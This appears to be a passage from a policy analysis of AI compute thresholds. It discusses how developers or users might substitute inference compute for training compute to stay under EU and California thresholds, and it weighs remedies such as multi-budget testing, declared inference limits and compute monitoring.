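Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1 took almost the same amount of compute to train, though Qwen3-14B fits on a single graphics card and R1 needs far more hardware to run. A threshold based on training compute would almost certainly put both models in the same category.

Caparelli Piochi also claims that an agent's inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train its model. That can be true of inference summed over all users, but not of any realistic single task. R1 would have to generate about 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training took. A task with 1,000 calls of 30,000 tokens each uses less than a millionth of that.

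The poster also acknowledges that declared budgets work only where a company controls the service, and that distillation needs a separate remedy. It adds that reasoning records help auditors only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

### Who could get around a threshold

Substitution is technically easiest for a developer just under a compute threshold. Suppose a company wants a model that would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, but stops at 9 × 10²⁴ to avoid the EU's stricter duties. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, it could make up the difference by using about two and a half to three times as many tokens per answer, which is well within the range the evidence covers.

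Training a smaller model and using more test-time compute to stay under a threshold would usually be a poor choice, since this saves compute overall only if the model is rarely used. A company that had expected to split 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs equally between training and answering would need between 6 and 7 × 10²⁵, assuming the same compute per token. Customers would also wait longer for answers. A company with a larger private model could instead distil it, which doesn't increase the compute needed for each answer.

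A university group or small firm that runs an open-weight model doesn't have to stay under any training-compute threshold, because running a model doesn't make someone its developer. With eight H100s, it can run a copy of gpt-oss-120b on each chip and make hundreds of attempts at a problem. The case for substituting test-time compute for model size is strong when a program can check the answers, and much weaker for long tasks such as AISI's simulated attack.

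For someone with one graphics card, the case is generally weak but strong in a few areas. Taken literally, the exchange rate implies that Qwen3-14B needs only four or five times as many tokens to match a model at the EU's threshold. The earlier evidence on missing facts, long tasks and poor selection makes that hard to believe except on problems whose answers can be checked. On those problems, the person can run the card for weeks instead of spending more money. What they can do depends mostly on what developers have released, and much less on the extra compute.

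### What the remedies would catch

Testing at several budgets is probably the best value. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer knows that the test hasn't reached the limit of the model's ability. Testing at several budgets costs little more than testing only at the largest, because testers can read the results for smaller budgets from the same runs. Ten full runs of AISI's longest test with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850, far less than preparing good tasks and search methods. Open-weight models have no maximum budget, so testers would have to choose one that a plausible attacker could afford. Such tests also don't address the risk from models that nobody is required to test.

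A company that already controls its service could easily adopt a declared limit on inference. But a limit per call doesn't restrict the total, because a user can make 64 calls and take a vote among the answers, or spread the calls over several accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore the limit, so for open models the declaration would only inform regulators. Keeping reasoning records could help investigators after an incident, but it would require more storage and intrude more on privacy.

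Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold, so that the law would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOPs and also models above perhaps 10²⁴ that were trained to use a lot of inference. Reasoning models were a small group when he first proposed this, but most developers have since adopted such training, so the rule would now be close to an ordinary threshold of 10²⁴. It would cover R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, but not gpt-oss-20b, and would place duties on many more developers. MIRI's team has proposed a much stricter international agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ and require approval for those above 10²², including even the run for the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's examples.

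Basing duties on company size would cover a large developer that keeps its models just below a compute threshold. Regulators could examine how a large company develops and uses all its models, including those it never releases and those it distils. Ord mentions this approach as a way to address secret progress inside companies. Small companies would avoid compliance costs, but a small team can release a dangerous open model that people anywhere could use. California's law only partly follows this approach, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies that have both enough revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

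Governments could also monitor large users of compute. Under a 2023 American executive order, officials proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such rules could detect someone who rents thousands of chips to run a model, but they would miss smaller uses. Ten thousand attempts by Qwen3-14B take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs by the 2N rule, which is less than a millionth of the EU's threshold and can be done at home. Ord adds that users can divide inference between many data centres far more easily than training. A reporting limit low enough to include these cases would also cover an enormous number of ordinary customers.

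The last good opportunity to stop a person or small group from misusing open weights is before the weights are released. To catch a dangerous small model, a regulator needs results from tests that allow many attempts, tools and a suitable verifier. The EU can already act on such results by designating the model. Ord notes that California's law grants no comparable power, so the state would have to amend it first.
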